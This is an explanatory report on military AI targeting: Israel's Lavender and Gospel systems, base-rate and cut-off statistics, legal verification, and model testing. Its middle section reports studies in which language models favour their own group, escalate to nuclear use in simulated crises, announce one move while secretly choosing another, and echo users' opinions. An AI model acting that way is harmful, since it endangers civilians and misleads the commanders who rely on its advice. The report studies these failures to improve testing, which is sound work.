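Lavender identifies people, while the Gospel, according to Human Rights Watch, lists buildings and other structures to attack. Media reports say these include tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures the military strikes to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably also uses positive-unlabelled learning, but less is public about how it works.

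Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that if several intelligence reports about a militant mention the same location, the software can propose it as a place of interest. That location would probably be his home, so any mistake about him would extend to the house and everyone in it.

The Israeli military says the Gospel has helped it identify enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). GRIP (2025), a Belgian research institute, contrasts a senior intelligence official's promise of minimal damage to non-combatants with the high number of civilian casualties. That number alone does not show whether the software chose the wrong buildings, because it also depends on the size of the bombs and how many deaths commanders accepted.

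A tool named Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people marked as targets and alerts operators when those people enter a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool that does this but could not confirm further technical details. The organization warns that phone data are not accurate enough to establish that a given person is in a given place. Estimating a phone's position from nearby cell towers is imprecise even when the network works normally, and Gaza had lost much of its electricity and telephone network.

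Several small uncertainties can add up to a large one. Suppose a man is 90 per cent likely to be a fighter, 90 per cent likely to still have the phone and 90 per cent likely to still be at home when the bomb lands. If these probabilities are independent, the strike has about a 73 per cent chance of hitting a fighter at home. Abraham's sources said that strikes sometimes hit a house when the target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time.

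### What the Israeli military disputes

The IDF told the Guardian in 2024 that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It said the supposed system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It added that analysts must examine each target independently. According to Wood and colleagues, Israel has also compared the software to a glorified Excel sheet.

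The denial that any such software exists appears to conflict with the Unit 8200 talk, a recording of which Abraham obtained. The officer told his audience, "We rank the results and determine the threshold", and said the tool had identified commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. A tool that ranks people by their likeness to known militants predicts who is a militant, whatever the military calls the database that holds the results. The IDF's reply could still be accurate if Israel had stopped using that tool by 2024, but the IDF did not say that it had.

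How officers used the results is harder to establish, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous witnesses. In *‘NAZA’*, Abraham and Szor (2026) describe interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, for a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. They say that in many cases the target turned out to be absent. The IDF objected that it could not verify the service and role of one soldier who made a central allegation, according to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026).

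The military's fullest rebuttal came from an unnamed official in i24NEWS's *IDF: ‘NAZA’ documentary misrepresents Gaza targeting process* (2026). The official, who relied on viewers' accounts and press coverage because the military had not seen the full film, described seven stages:

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
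3. Operational staff choose the munition and timing.
4. Legal advisers review the plan.
5. A commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
6. Staff check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike.
7. A separate unit assesses the result.

The official claimed everyone in the film had worked in the first stage and so could not know what happened later. For example, an analyst might have seen a high estimate of civilian deaths without learning that planners later switched to a smaller bomb. The official also said AI does not produce target lists. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* likewise describes air force officers and military lawyers taking part in decisions.

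Both reports dispute the claim of hasty approval, but they relay the military's own account of its procedures and so don't independently refute the claim. The seven stages would be a strong answer if the later ones re-examined who the target was, but only the second clearly does. An officer choosing a bomb, or a lawyer comparing expected deaths with the value of killing a militant, may accept without checking that the man is a militant. The i24NEWS report doesn't give the length of the second stage in October 2023 or the number of names rejected at that stage, and both would bear directly on B.'s figure of 20 seconds.

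The IDF also denies that its binding directives ever automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. The official thought the witness had probably confused such a permission with the number at which a more senior commander must approve a strike. This is plausible, but soldiers could also have come to treat that number as an allowance, and a written directive would not show this.

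Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks the IDF describes how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe what happened under pressure. He bases this partly on the pace of the bombing. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and he estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty for targeting at a time. But if they had divided the work equally, each target would have had about 17 minutes of a lawyer's time. That is a short time to review a strike on a house full of people, but far longer than 20 seconds. Some of the targets were also probably known Hamas sites that analysts had approved before the war.

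Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott's article that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target and that reporting based on unnamed sources calls for extreme caution. He is right that the pace alone doesn't prove officers skipped checks.

### What outsiders still don't know

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully assess the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. Even the type of model is uncertain. Human Rights Watch infers from the talk that it uses positive-unlabelled learning, while legal scholar Emelie Andersin, in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, calls it supervised learning, in which every training example has a label.

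Several missing facts would change how one judges Lavender:

- how the analysts who checked the sample defined an affiliation with Hamas
- which cut-off was in force when they drew the sample, and how far it later fell
- how many of the 37,000 people the military attacked, and on what further evidence
- how many of those it attacked were civilians

The training records, the sample results and a log of cut-offs would settle the first two. The IDF could show them to a reviewer with security clearance without publishing the names.

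### How a small error rate produces a long list of civilians

In the imaginary town, a profile of armed men in groups flagged mostly civilians. Even a far more accurate system can wrongly flag many civilians when it scores a whole population. Suppose a territory has 2.3 million people, including 30,000 fighters. The system finds 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else.

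The system correctly flags 27,000 fighters. It also wrongly flags one per cent of the other 2.27 million people, or 22,700 civilians, so only 54 per cent of the 49,700 people on the list are fighters. Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms because civilians outnumber fighters by about 76 to one. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. For 90 per cent of the list to be right, the system could wrongly flag no more than 3,000 civilians, a false-alarm rate of about 0.13 per cent.

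| System | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of fighters, flags 1% of civilians | 27,000 | 22,700 | 54% |
| Finds 90% of fighters, flags about 0.13% of civilians | 27,000 | 3,000 | 90% |
| Finds 95% of fighters, flags 0.5% of civilians | 28,500 | 11,350 | 72% |

Someone who hears that a system is "90 per cent accurate" therefore needs to know whether it finds 90 per cent of the fighters or whether 90 per cent of the people on its list are fighters. The first system in the table finds 90 per cent of the fighters, but far fewer than 90 per cent of the people on its list are fighters.

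Lavender's reported 90 per cent was the share of people on its list who were correctly identified, since analysts sampled only people it had already selected. If the figure is right, Lavender separated the groups much better than the first system in the table. But if the same rate held for all 37,000 names, 3,700 of them were wrong. Sampling also adds some uncertainty. With a sample of 300 names, for example, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so roughly 2,400 to 5,000 of the 37,000 names could be wrong.

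The definition and the cut-off matter more than the margin of error. Abraham says the check was for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing, so the share of actual fighters may have been lower than 90 per cent. The result also applies only to the cut-off in use when the analysts drew the sample.

The last row of the table shows what can happen if the force then lowers the cut-off. The list gains 1,500 fighters and 8,350 civilians compared with the row above. About 85 per cent of the added names are civilians, although the list as a whole is still 72 per cent correct. Whenever a force lowers its cut-off, it should check a fresh sample drawn only from the added names, because a sample of the whole list would partly hide the higher error rate among them.

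Errors also concentrate among civilians who share a proxy with fighters. Suppose that 20,000 of the civilians are police officers and rescue workers who use their phones much as fighters do, and that the second system in the table wrongly flags 2,000 of them but only 1,000 of the other 2.25 million civilians. A police officer or rescue worker has a one in ten chance of being on the list, and any other civilian has a one in 2,250 chance. The overall false-alarm rate is still 0.13 per cent, so readers of a report that gives only this figure would miss the problem. Testers have to work out the rate for each group that might share a proxy with fighters, and to do that they need to know who belongs to it.

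### How costs set the cut-off

Even with sound data, somebody has to choose the cut-off. Decision theory offers a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a man is a fighter, *C_f* the harm of wrongly flagging a civilian and *C_m* the harm of missing a fighter.

Flagging him is a mistake if he is a civilian, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C_f*. Leaving him off the list is a mistake if he is a fighter, so its expected cost is *p* × *C_m*. Flagging costs less when

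*p* > *C_f* / (*C_f* + *C_m*)

If wrongly flagging a civilian is nine times as bad as missing a fighter, the cut-off is 9/10, or 0.9. If missing a fighter is nine times as bad, it is 1/10, or 0.1. A man with a 0.3 probability of being a fighter becomes a suspect only under the second policy, on the same evidence. Adversarial framing can therefore enter through the weighting of these errors alone, and a reviewer who examined only the training data and the model would miss it.

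The rule can also be used to work out the ratio implied by a cut-off. If a force attacks anyone whose probability of being a fighter is 0.6 or more, it is acting as though killing a civilian were only 1.5 times as bad as missing a fighter, since 0.6 divided by 0.4 is 1.5. Officials may readily approve the cut-off even if they would never put that ratio in writing. A legislator can ask them to state the ratio and defend it. The calculation is valid only if the scores are true probabilities, and there is no public evidence that a Lavender score of 60 meant a 60 per cent chance that the person was a fighter.

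The right cut-off depends on what happens to the people above it. A low cut-off can be sensible if an analyst will spend an hour reading each person's file, because a wrong entry wastes an hour and intrudes on someone's privacy. The same cut-off is indefensible if the next step is to bomb the people on the list. According to Abraham's sources, the army had used Lavender as an auxiliary tool before it approved the lists for general use. A cut-off suited to the earlier purpose would have been too low for the later one.

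For junior militants, the officers described the opposite of what the rule requires. They said these targets had little military importance, and one called them "garbage targets". Because missing such a person does little harm, the cut-off should have been higher for them than for commanders, and the checks at least as careful. Instead, the officers said, junior targets got the briefest checks, and the cut-off fell when targets ran short. Thousands of junior fighters together pose a serious threat, but the benefit of removing each one still has to outweigh the risk of being wrong about him.

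The rule leaves out the rest of the household. It also allows enough military benefit to justify a civilian's death, whereas the law forbids attacking a civilian at all. The rule can show the values behind a cut-off, but it can't make an attack lawful.

### Why passing a cut-off does not make a target lawful

A high score means that a person's records resemble those of people on a list. It does not establish that he has a fighting role or is taking a direct part in hostilities. Human Rights Watch argues that scoring a whole population for suspicion reverses the presumption of civilian status. The score alone would do so only if the force treated it as enough to make someone a target. The IDF agrees in principle that it is not enough, since its directives require analysts to verify each target independently, but whether analysts did so is disputed.

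The law sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be, and even an experienced analyst can misidentify someone. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time is therefore not obviously worse than a human with the same accuracy. But that figure describes accuracy across many people, while the duty to verify applies to each particular target. One of Abraham's sources said that officers went ahead without being sure about an individual because "statistically it's fine". A force that can check a man's file might learn that he drives an ambulance, and a statistic about thousands of other men is a poor reason not to check.

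Independent checks help only if they use different evidence. An analyst who confirms a name by looking at the same phone contacts that raised the score will probably miss any error in that score. As Andersin explains, facial recognition can at most establish who someone is, not whether he is a civilian or has surrendered. It also produces false matches, especially in poor light, and whistleblowers have described wrongful arrests after biometric systems flagged civilians at checkpoints in Gaza.

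Lavender is a data-processing system, not an autonomous weapon, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots acknowledges, so people remain responsible for the attack. Even when they have the right man, they may use weak data to estimate how many civilians are near him. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had apparently posted online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and contained population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but they resembled data that journalists had described in a system for monitoring evacuations.

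A shortage of time is a weak excuse when the force itself created it. Troops under fire may have only seconds to decide, and the law requires them to take only feasible precautions. But a force that generates names faster than its analysts can examine them, and then bombs men asleep at home, has usually chosen its own pace. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) argues that deliberately cutting the time for verification cannot excuse a failure to take the precautions the law requires.

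## Hostility and escalation in language models that advise commanders

Lavender scored people from records such as their phone contacts, whereas a language model works with text. It predicts likely next words from patterns in the writing its developers trained it on. This lets it summarise intelligence reports, answer an officer's questions and draft a list of targets. Its wording can introduce adversarial framing without any score or cut-off. If a report lists "four lorries, contents unknown" and the model summarises this as "enemy resupply", a commander who reads only the summary won't know the contents were unknown.

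This can happen because the model learned hostility towards outsiders from its training text, because the officer's question already assumes an enemy, or because the model goes along with what the officer seems to believe.

### What Claude did inside Maven

According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Claude, a language model made by the US company Anthropic, became part of Maven in late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and to rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, it can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

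Klare describes what the combined system does without separating Claude's work from that of Maven's other software. Claude probably handled text, but it is much less certain that it proposed targets or ranked them. It may only have turned officers' questions into database searches. A model that does only that has little room to add hostility of its own, far less than one that ranks people by importance. Anthropic has since lost its military work in a dispute over permitted uses, and the Pentagon has turned to other suppliers, including OpenAI.

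Palantir, the company that makes Maven, also sells a data platform called MetaConstellation. According to Wood and colleagues, the platform includes language software that searches text for the location and intent of hostile actors. Palantir says users can query the platform in plain English. Someone has to decide who counts as hostile before such a search can begin.

Outsiders can't test either product, so the public evidence comes from experiments on general-purpose models.

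### Hostility learned from text

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, had 56 models, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each write 2,000 sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". This means that if 20 per cent of a model's "We are" sentences were negative, about 35 per cent of its "They are" sentences would be.

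Human writing on the web showed the same pattern somewhat less strongly, at 68 and 69 per cent. The researchers then trained three families of small models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats. Before this training, the odds of a negative sentence were 82 per cent higher for "They are" than for "We are", and afterwards they were 550 per cent higher. When they removed positive sentences about "us" and negative sentences about "them" from the posts, one of these models ended up about as biased as before the training, or less.

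This matters for armed forces that want to adapt a model to their own work, because their reports on an enemy are full of hostile acts by "them", and training on those reports could strengthen the association. Hu and colleagues used tweets, so the size of any such effect in military text is unknown. They also found that models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to outsiders than comparable models without that training, but not significantly less favourable to their own group.

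Removing the bias from inside a model is harder. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched four older open models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3 8B, for the internal connections that contribute most to the bias. Disrupting the top 1 per cent of these connections cut Llama-3's bias score by 36 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the same number of random connections. But the models also got worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text. Further training could also change which connections mattered, so an inspection may be out of date once a force has adapted the model.

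*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in small societies with arbitrary group names. Over ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. Chen then tested the agents one decision at a time. In the twelve OpenAI models with a clear bias, the group name alone produced a typical gap of about six points when the agent could not keep points for itself, and about two when it could. Tests in which a model gives up nothing by its answer, such as completing a sentence, may therefore exaggerate how much a label matters.

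In other tests, Chen replaced the ten rounds with invented histories. The table shows the points the agent gave its own group minus the points it gave the other group, when it could also keep points.

| Model | Group name only | After a history of groups favouring themselves | After an even-handed history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4 | 8.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
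| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-6 Astra and Sonnet 5.5 look almost unbiased when a tester gives them only a group name, but they take sides after reading about others who took sides. Opus 5.5 mostly does not. An intelligence file on a war is a long record of two groups harming each other, so a short test without that history could miss the bias. Chen's agents allocated points rather than choosing targets, so the results don't show how military systems behave, but they are a reason to test those systems with full files.

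Encouragingly, information about what a person has done can outweigh the group label. When a member of the agent's own group had been stingy and an outsider generous, 11 of the 15 OpenAI models favoured the outsider, though the four smallest still favoured the member of their own group.

### How the question changes the answer

The country named in an officer's question can change a model's advice. CSIS and Scale AI tested this with 400 scenarios in which they could replace "Actor A" and "Actor B" with real states, producing 66,473 questions. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The models tended to recommend more forceful action to the United States and Britain than to China and Russia. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini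 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and the smaller Llama model recommended force to the US and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, Russia or India.

For a US or British staff, this is the more dangerous direction. A model can be biased in favour of its user's country by recommending that the country attack more readily, even if its output contains nothing negative about the enemy.

But a difference in how a model treats countries counts as bias only against some standard for the right answer. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, use the voting record of the UN Security Council as that standard. They asked four older or smaller models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, to vote as each permanent member on 66 draft resolutions that had failed, and compared the results with the real votes. When voting as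 the US, Britain and France, all four models were more supportive of the drafts than those countries had been. GPT-4o-mini was far more obstructive than the real China and Russia, but the other three models were more supportive than the real China and close to Russia's record.

Another of their tests is less convincing. They told the models, falsely, that a permanent member had vetoed a resolution that had passed, and asked which member it probably was. Mistral's model named Russia in about 584 of some 650 cases. Choi and colleagues count this as bias because no member had vetoed the resolutions. But the models had to name someone, and Russia may have been the best guess. In the researchers' own scores, which are based on real votes, Russia ranked last of the five permanent members on five of the Council's eight functions.

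CSIS and Scale AI have also tested models on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios from eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This doesn't show that newer models have reversed the 2025 pattern, because the earlier test did not ask about nuclear weapons. The researchers decline to call the difference bias, since states have different nuclear doctrines and some of the models' explanations cited them.

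The researchers also added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no significant change. With some models, an officer who writes "this threatens our survival" may therefore get a different recommendation from one who gives only the facts.

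The models often gave different answers to the same question. Each model answered every prompt five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For DeepSeek, 42 per cent of those prompts produced both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A staff that asks only once has no sign that the model might give the opposite answer the next time.

The role that a prompt assigns can also affect a model's answers. In *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), a model told to answer as a white person predicted more sadness for a white person than for a black person in the same story. A prompt that begins "You are an intelligence officer of the Third Army" also assigns an identity, though a military identity may have a different effect.

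### Escalation in simulated crises

Games between models can show what happens when each side reacts to the other, which single questions cannot. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

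At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when they were losing. The mildest action they took was to return to the starting line, which made up 6.9 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear threat or attack.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more severe one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

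Deadlines made the largest difference. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its matches against other models. In games with a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons every time and won six of eight. Payne suggests that training had given it a preference for restraint that no longer held when waiting meant certain defeat. He acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details, and the number of games is small. But targeting staff constantly work to deadlines, and a model that was cautious when tested without time limits may not stay cautious under them.

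GPT-5.2 was also tested in the nuclear benchmark, published six months later, where no model chose to use nuclear weapons in as many as 2 per cent of its escalation answers. In the benchmark, the models gave a single recommendation, while in Payne's games they played to win against an opponent, with a memory of past moves. The different results suggest that the set-up can matter at least as much as the model. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra or the Claude 5.5 models, so how they would behave in such crises is unknown.

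### Agreement with the user

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If raters prefer answers that confirm what they already think, the model learns to agree with users, which researchers call sycophancy. If an officer writes "I think that's a launcher, do you agree?", the model could then repeat his guess as a second opinion. This is worse than an ordinary error because a commander may treat the officer's and the model's opinions as independent.

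The evidence for this in military use is indirect. Chen's agents copied other agents rather than agreeing with a user. The closest result comes from the nuclear benchmark, where the added sentences moved three models towards an option the prompt had suggested and left five roughly where they were. However, those sentences described a situation rather than an officer's opinion. A direct test would give the model the same image report three times, once with the officer saying it shows a launcher, once with the officer saying it shows a lorry, and once with the officer saying nothing.

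### From simulations to staff work

The invented crises differ from the work in Maven in several ways that limit what a legislator can learn from the results. For example, staff officers don't play 40-turn games against a language model.

The models in Payne's games played heads of state and decided whether to escalate. In some scenarios, one side's prompt included the line "this opportunity may not come again". A model inside Maven is used by a force whose political leaders have already gone to war, and for smaller tasks, such as summarising a report or sorting a list. A model's tendency to start wars in a game may be a poor guide to how it describes a lorry in a report. Hostility in small tasks may also be harder to notice, because people are unlikely to be alarmed by a summary.

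Fixed answer choices can also distort the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the nuclear questions, models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation answers and 39 per cent of the others. Most of the models' alternatives combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, which is closer to what a real adviser might write.

Human officers are supposed to filter the advice, and a good one would reject an absurd recommendation. A slightly hostile summary is harder to catch, because the officer would have to check the original report, which is the work the model was meant to save. Officers may also be hostile or inconsistent themselves, and the nuclear benchmark has no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier simulated US–China crisis in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, but those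 models are now old.

Training and instructions can reduce the problem. Instruction training lowered hostility in Hu and colleagues' experiment, and Chen's even-handed histories brought favouritism close to zero in every model. Jensen and colleagues (2025) recommend that armed forces evaluate models against their own doctrine and then train them further to fit it. Further training could make advice more consistent with the rules of engagement, but it could also teach the model the institution's assumptions about its enemy, as the partisan tweets did. The force would therefore need to repeat the tests afterwards.

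### Testing with the sides exchanged

An assessor can ask the force or its supplier to run two versions of the same case, with the sides exchanged in the second. The testers take a realistic report of an unidentified convoy, for example, swap the names of the two forces and change nothing else. They run each version many times, put any answer options in random order, and compare how often the model calls the convoy hostile. The test files should be as long as the ones officers use, because a history of conflict changed the behaviour of models that a bare label did not affect.

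A gap between the two versions is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, because a convoy behind enemy lines is more likely to carry rockets than one behind friendly lines. To judge whether the gap is justified, testers need cases with known answers, such as past reports on vehicles that investigators later identified.

With known answers, testers can also find a model that calls too many civilians hostile regardless of side, which the exchange test cannot detect. Suppose they use 100 reports on convoys that turned out to be civilian. One model calls 30 of them hostile when they are on the enemy's side and 10 when they are on its own. Another calls 60 hostile either way. The second model passes the exchange test perfectly, but it would endanger twice as many civilian convoys on the enemy's side as the first.

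Swapping names may also leave clues in place, such as a village, a type of lorry or a style of radio message that identifies the real side. And it covers only the two forces, so an aid agency or a neutral village needs versions of its own. A fuller test would add these variations:

- a deadline, and then none
- an officer who states an opinion, and then the opposite opinion
- the same report in the local language, since *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) varied both the language and the model's assigned patriotism when asking it to judge a country's account of an event
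- the original report alongside the model's summary, to see which doubts the summary left out

The results apply only to the version tested, with its instructions, documents and tools. If tests of Claude in Maven found no problems, that would be weak evidence about the model that replaces it.

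## Testing and legal review before use

Before a force uses a targeting system, someone has to find out how often it is wrong and whether the law allows the planned use. Both are harder once a war has started. Nobody counts the civilians a detector missed, and a supplier that has already been paid has less reason to share data.

### State the place and the use

The first thing to ask for is a written description of what the system is for. "Finds vehicles" is too vague to test. With a description like "Marks lorries in daylight drone video of the northern coast, for an analyst who looks at every mark", testers know which video to collect and what counts as an error. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a SIPRI study, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) want buyers to start even earlier, by asking whether they need AI for the job at all.

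The description should also state what kind of judgement the software makes. In *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, Sari and Evans (2026) point out that a system makes a factual determination when it labels an object as a type of vehicle, and a legal one when it labels the vehicle a military objective. The people using it remain responsible for both. If the description contains words such as "hostile" or "threat", the supplier has probably gone beyond factual labels, perhaps without noticing.

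### Test on data from that place

Maven's history shows that a model's performance can depend on where it is used. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks whose turrets had blown off.

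The best-known accuracy figures for Maven became public in 2024 and are now out of date. In tests, the software correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, while analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified 84 per cent. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

Reports on Project Maven's accuracy in its first months differ. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the software was about 80 per cent accurate a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, writes that more than half of its early detections were wrong. Both could be true. If a model finds 80 of the 100 people in a video but also marks 100 bushes as people, it has found 80 per cent of the people, but 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

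Computer vision has improved since those tests, so 60 per cent probably understates what Maven can do today. Outsiders will have trouble finding a current figure, because Kraus notes that the project's budget is secret and that journalists' freedom-of-information requests about it have failed for years. A legislator who wants one should ask for misses and false positives separately, with the place and season of the test.

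Testers should also give the same footage to analysts alone, to the software alone and to analysts using the software. According to the Modern War Institute (2026) at West Point, algorithms can identify objects on a larger scale than people can, but not necessarily more accurately. A force that buys software for its speed may therefore accept lower accuracy without deciding to. Software and people can also make different mistakes. During one live US raid, according to Kraus, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen.

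### What representative data cost

To remedy bias, Bruun and Bo recommend using data that represent the local population and having diverse teams collect and label them. Gathering such data requires more surveillance.

How much personal data testing requires depends on the system. A model that counts the civilians near a target needs pictures of many kinds of people, including people in wheelchairs, but not their names. A force could film volunteers or stage some of the scenes elsewhere. This footage won't match the local streets perfectly, so testers would still need some local footage, but far less.

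A model that scores people for membership of an armed group needs much more intrusive data about identifiable civilians. To check it for bias, testers also have to know which people are migrants, have disabilities or belong to minorities. The army would then hold a register of vulnerable people, which a later government or a hacker could use against them. The army would also have to collect most of this data in peacetime, and the records would lose value as soon as people fled.

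The remedy seems worth its drawbacks when a system counts civilians. The case for it is much weaker when a system scores individuals, because the additional surveillance mainly yields more proxies and still doesn't show who has a combat role. For autonomous weapons, Bruun and Bo suggest avoiding much of the problem by using them only where the risk of harmful bias is low, such as in an attack on clearly identifiable military objects in an area without civilians. A force that accepts this limit needs far less information about how the local population lives.

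### Report errors for each group and condition

A low average error rate in testing can obscure a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose a system wrongly flags 1 civilian in 1,000 in dry weather and 1 in 50 in heavy rain. The testers film in summer, so only 2 per cent of their trials take place in heavy rain, and the overall error rate is about 1.4 in 1,000. If the force then uses the same software in a season when it rains heavily half the time, the rate rises to 10.5 in 1,000, more than seven times the figure in the test report.

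Separate figures for each group and each kind of weather would reveal this, but they require a lot of trials. Even a test without a single error leaves room for doubt. Let *p* be the true error rate. One trial comes out clean with a probability of 1 − *p*, so *n* independent trials all come out clean with a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence look for the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

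(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials.

Those 3,000 trials cover one group in one condition. To get the same assurance for ten population groups by day, at night, in rain and in dust, testers need 40 separate tests.

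| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials for one group in one condition | Clean trials for ten groups in four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,200,000 |

An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not very low for a system that scores a whole population. In the earlier example of a territory with 2.27 million civilians, that rate would put 2,270 of them on the list.

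Good systems can also fail such a test by chance. If a system's true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half what the standard allows, it has only about a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. After one error, testers need about 4,700 trials in total to support the same claim. They should decide in advance how many trials to run, because a supplier who can keep repeating the test will eventually get an error-free run.

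The trials must also be independent, which testers can easily get wrong with video. At 30 frames a second, 3,000 frames make up 100 seconds of video. If the model recognises a woman as a civilian in the first frame, it will probably do so in the next 2,999, so the test is closer to one trial than to 3,000. An assessor should ask how many different people, places and days the test included.

Few forces will run 120,000 field trials, and simulation is cheaper. Goussac and Boulanin explain that testers of machine-learning systems rely mainly on simulations and operational tests because formal methods of proving reliability are hard to apply. They add that these tests only partly show how reliable a system is. A simulated dust storm, for example, tests the software against a programmer's model of dust, which may differ from real dust.

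A smaller test can still be useful if the force respects its limits. Suppose testers have run 300 trials without an error for people in wheelchairs by day and none at night. Their report should give an upper bound of 1 in 100 for the daytime error rate and leave the night figure blank, and the force shouldn't rely on the system at night to tell whether such people are present. An assessor can require the report to show these gaps even when the missing trials are too expensive to run.

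### Protected emblems and sites

Hospitals, ambulances and medics can carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal, and a blue and white shield marks cultural property. A system that searches for vehicles or buildings needs to be able to recognise these signs. If it can only output types of target, it will classify a marked ambulance as a van or a lorry.

Clean pictures of flags make this test too easy. Testers should include emblems that are covered in dust, seen at an angle, half hidden by a tree or captured at low resolution by a distant drone. They should also repeat the test with every sensor the system uses, because a painted cross that is obvious in daylight may not show up on a thermal camera. They should report these results separately, since errors on a few hundred ambulances would barely change an average over 100,000 vehicles.

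Passing that test would not be enough, because many protected places carry no emblem. A school, mosque or village clinic may look like any other building, and medical staff sometimes take emblems down for fear of attack. Testers also need to include unmarked sites and check whether the software treats a missing emblem as evidence that a building is military. An up-to-date no-strike list may protect these sites better than image recognition, and a test should establish whether the system checks the list before it nominates a building as a target.

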